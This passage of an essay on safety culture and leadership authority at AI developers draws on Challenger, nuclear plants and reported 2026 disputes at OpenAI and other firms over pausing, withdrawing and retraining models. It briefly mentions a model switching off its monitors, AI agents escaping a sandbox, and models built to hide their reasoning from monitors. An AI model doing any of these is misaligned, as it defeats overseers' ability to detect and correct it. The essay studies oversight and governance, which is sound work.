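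One employee's report of a problem can inform decisions to pause, withdraw and retrain. Suppose a researcher finds that a model in training switches off its monitors when it can. The company could pause the run, restrict an earlier model from the same family that customers already use, and change the rewards that reinforced the behavior, but it won't consider any of these steps if her manager doesn't pass the finding on.

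Warnings from outside the company partly make up for this, because users' complaints don't have to pass through its managers. Outside warnings help little with a decision to pause, so it depends far more on internal warnings than a decision to withdraw does.

### Reason's argument about layers of defence

*Achieving a Safe Culture* (1998), by the psychologist James Reason, argues that culture is the cause most likely to weaken all of a hazardous industry's safeguards together. These safeguards are varied and spread across the organization. A local fault, such as a broken gauge or a careless shift, can disable one or two of them, but only something equally widespread can weaken them all. Culture is that widespread because staff in every department share it, including those who maintain the alarms and those who answer them.

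James Reason divided a good safety culture into parts that managers can work on separately. In a reporting culture, people admit errors and near misses. That requires a just culture, in which staff trust the company to forgive honest mistakes and know which behavior it will punish. In a flexible culture, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. In a learning culture, the company changes its practice in response to what it hears.

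Reason hoped that a strong safety culture would keep an organization moving toward safety whoever led it and whatever its commercial worries. His argument has a weakness when applied to AI developers, because money and leadership are just as widespread as culture and help to shape it. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, senior bonuses rewarded production more than safety, which suggests that commercial pressure and leadership often steer the culture instead.

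### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had made the joint's rubber O-rings too stiff to seal it. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared this. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, recounts that they recommended postponing the launch the night before because of the freezing forecast. NASA's managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument.

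In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes careful people's decisions to keep flying the space shuttle with a joint they knew was faulty to the normalization of deviance. A group sees that its equipment isn't behaving as designed, studies the problem and finds a reason to accept it. The group then judges the next surprise against this new normal, so it can move far from the original standard in steps that each look reasonable.

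The designers of the space shuttle's booster had expected no damage to the O-rings that sealed its joints. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. Tests on deliberately cut rings suggested that a ring would still seal with much deeper damage, so the engineers accepted the erosion. Later flights caused more erosion, and gas began to leak past the first ring to the backup. In 1985 NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the joint, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

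Before the Challenger disaster, NASA treated the gap between the O-ring damage it had seen and the damage that would break the seal as a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, disagreed. He argued that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, and a successful flight didn't make the next one safe.

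Feynman also found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

A gap that size between risk estimates can settle a decision before anyone discusses it. Suppose losing a shuttle would cost $10 billion and postponing a launch would cost $1 million. A manager and an engineer could then reach opposite decisions without either being reckless. The manager, who puts the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100,000, sees an expected loss of $100,000 and launches. The engineer, who puts it at 1 in 100, sees an expected loss of $100 million and waits.

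On the night before the Challenger launch, managers expected the engineers to show that it was unsafe, and the engineers struggled to do so. They argued from the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, which showed no clear link with temperature. When the commission later added the flights without damage, the link between cold and damage was obvious. Rings were damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of the other twenty. AI testers who sense a fault that no evaluation measures are in much the same position as the engineers.

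Feynman and Vaughan point to different remedies. Feynman accused NASA's management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", which suggests that better managers would have stopped the launch. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that Thiokol's own engineers had helped to accept the damage in earlier reviews. If she is right, new managers would have come to accept it too. But at least one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, never saw the damage as normal. Six months before the launch, he warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could kill people.

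A company's response to a surprise is the best sign of whether it is learning or drifting. A company that is learning tightens its limits or stops the work until it understands what happened, while a drifting company loosens its limits to fit the result. OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in showed learning, because it halted research runs and introduced stricter rules. Responding this way will be harder after a tenth such incident if the previous nine have ended without disaster.

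### Measuring safety culture

Engineers have tried to measure safety culture without waiting for accidents. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of 2,876 employees at 63 plant sites, covering almost the whole American nuclear industry. The survey asked about topics such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of decisions. The researchers then compared each site's answers with records of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's findings. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better on several of these measures.

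That is useful evidence that staff know something about their plant's safety, but the correlations were far too weak to predict an accident at a particular site. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A correlation of 0.3 would exceed that threshold, but differences in culture would account for only 9% of the variation in performance.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A poor culture may lead to more shutdowns, but staff who have recently been through several shutdowns may also think worse of their managers. A plant with old equipment and a tight budget could have low morale and frequent faults without either causing the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same plants repeatedly and check whether culture changes before performance does.

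The American navy created its SUBSAFE program after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. The program combined checks on hull safety with a culture of questioning and self-criticism. *Reflections on safety* notes that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure. This record is encouraging, but submarine losses were already rare and the program changed inspections as well as attitudes, so the record doesn't show how much the culture contributed.

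### Years of security warnings at OpenAI

Nobody has comparable measurements for AI developers. The evidence about them comes from reporters, employees and lawsuits, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. One complaint was that anybody with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

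Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed environments) where researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools and did not always test the changes. Reuters doesn't connect the changes to the July 2026 escape, but untested changes could leave weaknesses that an escaping model could use.

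A company can't safely continue training a dangerous model if the sandbox isn't secure, and it can't correct a stolen copy at all. A warning about security is therefore partly a warning that the company may not be able to correct a model later.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate storage with strict access controls, and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That would be a large response, but it would have come years after the first reported warnings and just after the Hugging Face break-in.

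Some of the incidents are well documented. OpenAI acknowledges that an outsider got into its internal messaging channels in 2023. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, and OpenAI thanked them for sharing what they found. The claim that staff repeatedly warned management rests on unnamed sources who broadly agree with one another. The explanation for why management didn't do more is an inference by people who disagreed with management.

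Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more specific accusation. In 2023 he wrote a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage and shared it with some board members after the outsider's intrusion. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. He also says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, he was told the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned again. The main official reason was a leak, involving a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. If his account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a security concern past his managers to board members.

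### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A similar dispute broke out around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

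The three had also been arguing about how future models should work. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text to catch misbehavior. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had OpenAI's permission to give Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, a version without company secrets.

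On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, then found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which Greenblatt denies. OpenAI fired the three researchers a week later, in simultaneous meetings.

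| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | A pretext for punishing outspoken staff or those who worked with outsiders |
| Confidential information | A serious breach of trust, with details kept private | They never shared any outside the company |
| Use of Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
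| Korbak's contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked OpenAI to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI's research leaders said its decisions to fire three safety researchers were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that the company fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

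Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without the evidence OpenAI has kept private. Any company may investigate a leak, and a rival would want designs for new models. Anthropic also forbids its employees to share its model architectures with METR. But the researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, so they have had no specific charge to answer.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. In what Reason calls a just culture, people know which behavior is acceptable and which is punishable. The three researchers say they worked within the norms of the time. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they worry that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". Korbak says colleagues have told him so. His report is second-hand and he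 has a grievance, but one would expect such fear when staff see three people lose their jobs and can't tell which act was the offence.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to back away from outside evaluators. It hasn't done so entirely. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms still give OpenAI some control over what staff can pass on. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo Research, one of the four, as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that.

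### Resignations and lawsuits

Safety staff had been leaving OpenAI for years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures in the first months of 2024 among people known for their safety concerns, including two reported dismissals. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on controlling very powerful AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team struggled to get enough.

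In June 2024 nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, and called in a letter for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. One of the organizers said that some current employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation (*OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

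David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had worked on its safety process, which gives his criticism more weight. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI releases systems, finds their problems and then strengthens its safeguards, and that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable, with the failures growing as the models do. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slower planning and more redundancy. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done so days before the essay appeared, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal alignment tests.

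Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Hindustan Times reports that METR's findings about OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. His resignation is stronger evidence of fear about the technology than of a broken reporting culture at Anthropic.

Departures are a poor measure of safety culture. People who leave in protest are the ones who disagreed most, and the satisfied majority rarely write publicly about the company. A large, closely watched company will also produce more public resignations than a small one. Some departures are stronger evidence because they cost the employee money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up shares to remain free to criticize it. Whatever the motive, each departure also leaves fewer people who can recognize a fault and are willing to argue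 about it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and blamed the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office claims that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Better monitoring would help a company that missed the signs, but a company that ignored them already had the information. In an earlier suit, Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

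No court has tested California's allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company has published technical and independent reports on the attack, which is some evidence that it is willing to learn, but Bonta's office says the company has been much less forthcoming with investigators.

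A fair comparison between developers would need the same evidence from each. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, comes closest to providing this. In the summer 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. But the grades rest mostly on published policies and the companies' own answers, and a written policy is poor evidence of what employees expect to happen to them if they raise concerns. OpenAI was then the only developer in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and a year later it was accused of punishing people who spoke up.

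### Whether staff expect to stop

A pause depends especially on culture because so many people have to go along with it. Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, explored this in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023). Several developers broadly share the plan named in his title. A company builds a somewhat stronger AI, uses it to work out how to make the next one safe, and goes further only when it is ready.

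Arnold points out that the plan works only if the company can stop at any stage for as long as the safety work takes, which might be years. Executives can't do that alone. They depend on researchers who mostly joined to build the most advanced models and could easily find jobs at a rival. If these researchers have never seriously expected to stop, they will treat precautions as obstacles, look for readings of the rules that let work continue, or leave. Arnold concludes that staff must see an indefinite pause as a real possibility well before one is needed, and that leaders must keep this readiness among their top few priorities.

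He distinguishes safety culture from general trustworthiness. His own team moves fast and sometimes breaks its website, which he considers reasonable because a broken page does little harm. Although the team is honest and capable, it would have to change how it works before anyone should trust it with dangerous AI.

Whether a team expects that it might have to stop also affects its decisions about withdrawal and retraining. A team that assumes the next training run will start on Monday will want to close a fault by Friday, so it will prefer a patch that passes the tests to discarding the model. It will also tend to treat an ambiguous sign of trouble in the deployed version as minor.

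One could reply to Arnold that a company can't lead the field if it puts caution ahead of leading, and that if it puts caution second, it will sacrifice caution whenever the two conflict. Very strict rules can also backfire, because people who find most of them pointless stop following the ones that matter. These objections give reason to doubt that a leading developer can have the culture Arnold describes, but they don't make the plan any safer without that culture.

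Attitudes have changed since Arnold wrote. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, KJZZ reports. By November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to halt training altogether, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources and summarized in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Others thought they could fix the problems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic as telling Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

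This falls short of Arnold's condition. Supporting a slowdown that includes every rival is much easier than accepting one that applies only to your own employer. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were also too short to test that condition, since staff who stop for two weeks can expect to return to the same project.

### What could be observed beforehand

Skeptics object that "culture" can explain any accident after the fact. A large company produces many warnings every week, and most turn out to be false alarms. After a disaster, investigators search the files, find a correct warning that the company ignored and blame its culture, though they would have found one at a company with an excellent culture too.

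The objection fairly applies to many accident reports. One can answer it by defining in advance what a poor culture would look like. Each step in handling a warning leaves records that an auditor could count before anything goes wrong.

| Step | What an auditor could measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of runs that staff or software monitor; faults that outsiders find first | Outsiders find most of the serious faults |
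| Reporting | Near misses reported each month; anonymous survey of willingness to report | Reports fall while activity rises |
| Passing up | Days until a report reaches someone with authority; what its summary leaves out | Doubts disappear from the version executives see |
| Being believed | Gap between engineers' and executives' estimates of the same risk | Executives' figures are far lower |
| Triggering action | Launches that reviewers delayed; limits that managers waived or changed after a result | No delays and many waivers |

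NASA would have done badly on several of these measures before the Challenger accident. It had repeatedly waived the launch constraint on the booster joint, and its managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. Both problems could have been found in 1985, the year before the accident.

An auditor could also test directly whether warnings reach someone who can stop the work. With the agreement of a few board members, she could plant 20 realistic but invented warnings at each of two developers over a year. Suppose 18 reach such a person at one company and only 9 at the other. She would then predict, before any incident, that the second company will more often fail to pause, withdraw or retrain when a real fault appears. If both companies correct their models equally often, that would be evidence against the culture explanation.

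If almost every planted warning arrives intact and the company still refuses real corrections, the test suggests instead that its leaders are hearing the warnings and deciding against them.

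## Leadership judgment and final authority

At most AI developers, the chief executive and a few close colleagues decide whether to pause training, withdraw a model or retrain it. They read the evidence, choose how much proof to demand, and can overrule almost everyone who disagrees. If they misjudge a danger, the error is likely to affect all three decisions.

### How one judgment affects three decisions

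Leaders with the same evidence can make opposite decisions if they set different burdens of proof. Suppose testers report a 30% chance that a new model and an older one already in use share a serious fault. A leader who wants proof of danger before acting, say a chance above 50%, will keep training the new model, leave the older one in use and retrain neither. If the leader instead wants proof of safety before continuing, say a chance below 5%, they will pause training, withdraw the older model and retrain both.

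If one leader decides whether to pause, withdraw and retrain a model, and misreads the evidence one time in five, all three decisions will be wrong together one time in five. Giving each decision to a different executive would help only partly if all three read the same briefing, because they would make some of the same mistakes.

A leader's opinion also changes what staff report. A manager who knows that the chief executive considers a danger far-fetched has less reason to report it, so the chief executive hears fewer warnings and becomes more confident in that opinion. In the threshold model, the leader both gives the harm too little weight and receives less of the warning.

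### Mistaken beliefs, interests and escalation

Leaders may refuse a necessary correction because they misjudge the danger, have a stake in the answer, or are committed to an earlier decision. NASA's managers, for example, underestimated how likely they were to lose a shuttle. Better evidence can correct this kind of misjudgment, which is as likely to make a leader too cautious as too bold.

A leader's interests bias her errors in one direction. If her wealth or reputation depends on the next model, she may accept weak evidence that it is safe and demand strong evidence that it isn't. She may do this sincerely, and more evidence then helps less because she judges it with the same bias.

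Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. The students then read that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

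Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the division chosen earlier between $8 million and $10 million on average. Bad news led people to invest more, but mainly when the original decision was their own. The money was imaginary and the students had no careers at stake, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in a real company.

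Staw and two colleagues studied 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks that replaced more of their senior managers later set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. New managers may find it easier to admit that a loan has failed because they didn't approve it. But financial trouble may also lead a bank both to replace its managers and to recognize its bad loans.

At an AI developer, escalation is most likely to affect the choice between patching a model and discarding it. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a training run that needs another $100 million, then finds a fault that cuts the finished model's value to $80 million. It should stop, because finishing would cost more than the result is worth, but the leader who approved the run may see only that it is 90% complete. If the finished model would still be worth $300 million, the company should finish it,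 so continuing after bad news isn't proof of escalation.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives all final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The group decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The board can reverse a leader's decision or order a different course.

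In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. When deciding safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

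The nonprofit also kept the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the corporation's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Altman sat on the committee until 2024.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticized the restructuring, quotes his 2026 court testimony that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said it had met no pushback. The committee therefore has some influence, though outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

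Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the corporation's board, although OpenAI had promised a second within a year of the restructuring. Directors who sit on both boards must consider the share price in almost every discussion but ignore it when they discuss safety, and nobody can check whether they manage this.

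The committee also depends on the people it oversees for information. When OpenAI made it independent in 2024, the company said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The rule about shareholders' interests can't stop the committee from forming a mistaken belief based on a briefing.

The published terms of the agreements mention only halting a release. But the committee oversees development as well as deployment, so its power to require safeguards may also allow it to stop a training run or withdraw a model. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security issues". In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. The charter doesn't name anyone to decide when a project is that close.

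A second safety policy complicates OpenAI's rules on pausing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and mostly covers models it has released. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework omits the Preparedness Framework's duty to stop developing a model with Critical capabilities. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so the law supports safeguards at release more than it supports a pause. OpenAI says it will continue to use both documents.

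*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public. It says the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and the committee may oversee them. This wording doesn't require either body to agree before the company goes ahead.

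### Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic divides authority among its chief executive, a Responsible Scaling Officer, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer, a staff member, makes sure the company carries out its scaling policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Until the policy's 2026 rewrite, the chief executive and the officer together judged whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to tell the board and the trust about a decision to deploy before going ahead, but the policy did not require either body's approval.

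An officer with a say in the decision can catch the chief executive's mistakes if the two judge the danger differently. But he is a weaker check on decisions swayed by personal interests because, as a co-founder, he also has wealth and reputation tied to the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better protected against such interests because its trustees are not allowed to own shares in the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees can select and remove a number of directors that grows over time to a majority of the board.

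This power is slow to use, because the trust would have to change the board and the new board would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. It might work against a leader who resisted every correction for a year, but it would be of little use during an incident that lasts a weekend. The trust has a direct veto in at least one situation, when a risk report relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

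According to the 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the trust failed, but investors united against a costly correction could use it to weaken the body meant to be independent of them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, approve the response to a dangerous capability, but the framework doesn't specify which council prevails if they disagree. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of shareholder votes.

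Meta's framework from the same month leaves the judgment to unnamed senior decision-makers. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of shareholder votes, so the other directors can't remove him if he objects.

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has a plainer rule about withdrawal. Its 2025 risk framework says the company would temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The framework assigns particular risks to staff called "risk owners", but doesn't make clear whether one of them could order a shutdown that Musk opposed.

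| Developer | Who decides | Who inside the company can overrule | What the published rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Board; its safety committee on releases | Whether the committee alone can stop training or withdraw a model |
| Anthropic | Chief executive, by approving a risk report | Board; the trust in some cases and by choosing directors | How the trust could act in an emergency |
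| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Google and Alphabet executives; Alphabet's board | Which council prevails in a disagreement |
| Meta | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Zuckerberg | Who the decision-makers are |
| xAI | No named approver | Musk | Who can order a shutdown |

All five policies focus on whether to develop or release a model. None assigns responsibility for deciding whether to patch a faulty model or discard it, although the decision can mean losing months of work. By default, it belongs to whoever runs research and, above them, to the chief executive.

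### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman. They explained only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

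OpenAI's board was legally entitled to fire Sam Altman, and no investor could veto the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the firing minutes before the public did. Over the weekend it offered to hire Altman and Brockman, then promised jobs to any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including board member Ilya Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned.

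Employees had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. By late Tuesday the company had agreed to reinstate him. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had criticized Altman but supported his return because she believed the company might collapse, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

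The episode showed that a board's legal power has little effect if staff can leave together and a partner can hire them all. The same people could resist a long pause, since it would threaten the same shares and partnership. Withdrawal is less likely to provoke this kind of revolt, because researchers don't have to give up their work when an older model is restored for a few weeks.

However, the board wasn't trying to enforce a correction. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave staff almost no explanation and had no permanent replacement ready. A board that presented evidence of a specific danger and asked for a delay might get far more support, and Kolter's account of two delays without pushback suggests that a modest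 request can succeed.

### Murati's testimony about the safety board

Some of the directors' concerns became clearer in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts press reports of Murati's recorded testimony under oath. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes a similar incident involving GPT-4 Turbo, in which OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati he had not said the model could skip review.

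Murati also said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. If an executive does this, colleagues who might together have objected to a launch can each believe someone else has approved it.

OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to damage a competitor of his own AI company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI, profit from it and even pass control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). These replies concern Musk's motives and, even if true, would not settle what Altman told Murati.

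On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They did not rule on the merits of his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

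Murati's testimony is sworn and specific, but she had fallen out with Altman and now runs a rival company. If her account is accurate, it shows a weakness in any internal review. A safety board can examine only the models sent to it, so a leader who decides which models need review can avoid the board without overruling it. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this weakness by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases, although leaders can still act without the group.

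### Zuckerberg and Meta's chatbots

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed Meta staff to loosen restrictions on chatbots that play characters, including romantic ones, to make the chatbots more engaging. Its reporters also found that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards and called the newspaper's tests contrived, but it tightened some restrictions after seeing the results.

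Internal Meta messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to Reuters, employees wrote in 2024 that they had asked for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that the record showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

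Both accounts could be partly true, since a leader can forbid the worst content and still reject a control that staff want. The messages are second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because employees were describing his position to one another, but they suggest that staff treated his preference as final. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version with parental controls. This partial withdrawal came almost two years after staff had asked for a milder safeguard, and after considerable outside pressure.

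### Boards, executive pay and recalls

Research on other industries offers some evidence that a company's leaders affect when it corrects a product. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 listed American companies between 2002 and 2013. It compared each company with itself over time, as women joined or left its board, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies.

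Companies with women on their boards recalled the most dangerous medical products 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35% reduction in delay, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Medtech Insight's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* quotes a related estimate that a 10% increase in women's share of the board was associated with recalls 16 days, or 20%, sooner. Both estimates imply a typical delay of about 80 days.

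*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) reports that having one woman on the board made no difference to the speed of these recalls, but having two or more made them faster. One possible reason is that a lone newcomer finds it hard to challenge the rest of a board, whereas two can support each other. If so, the number of people willing to dissent may matter as much as who they are.

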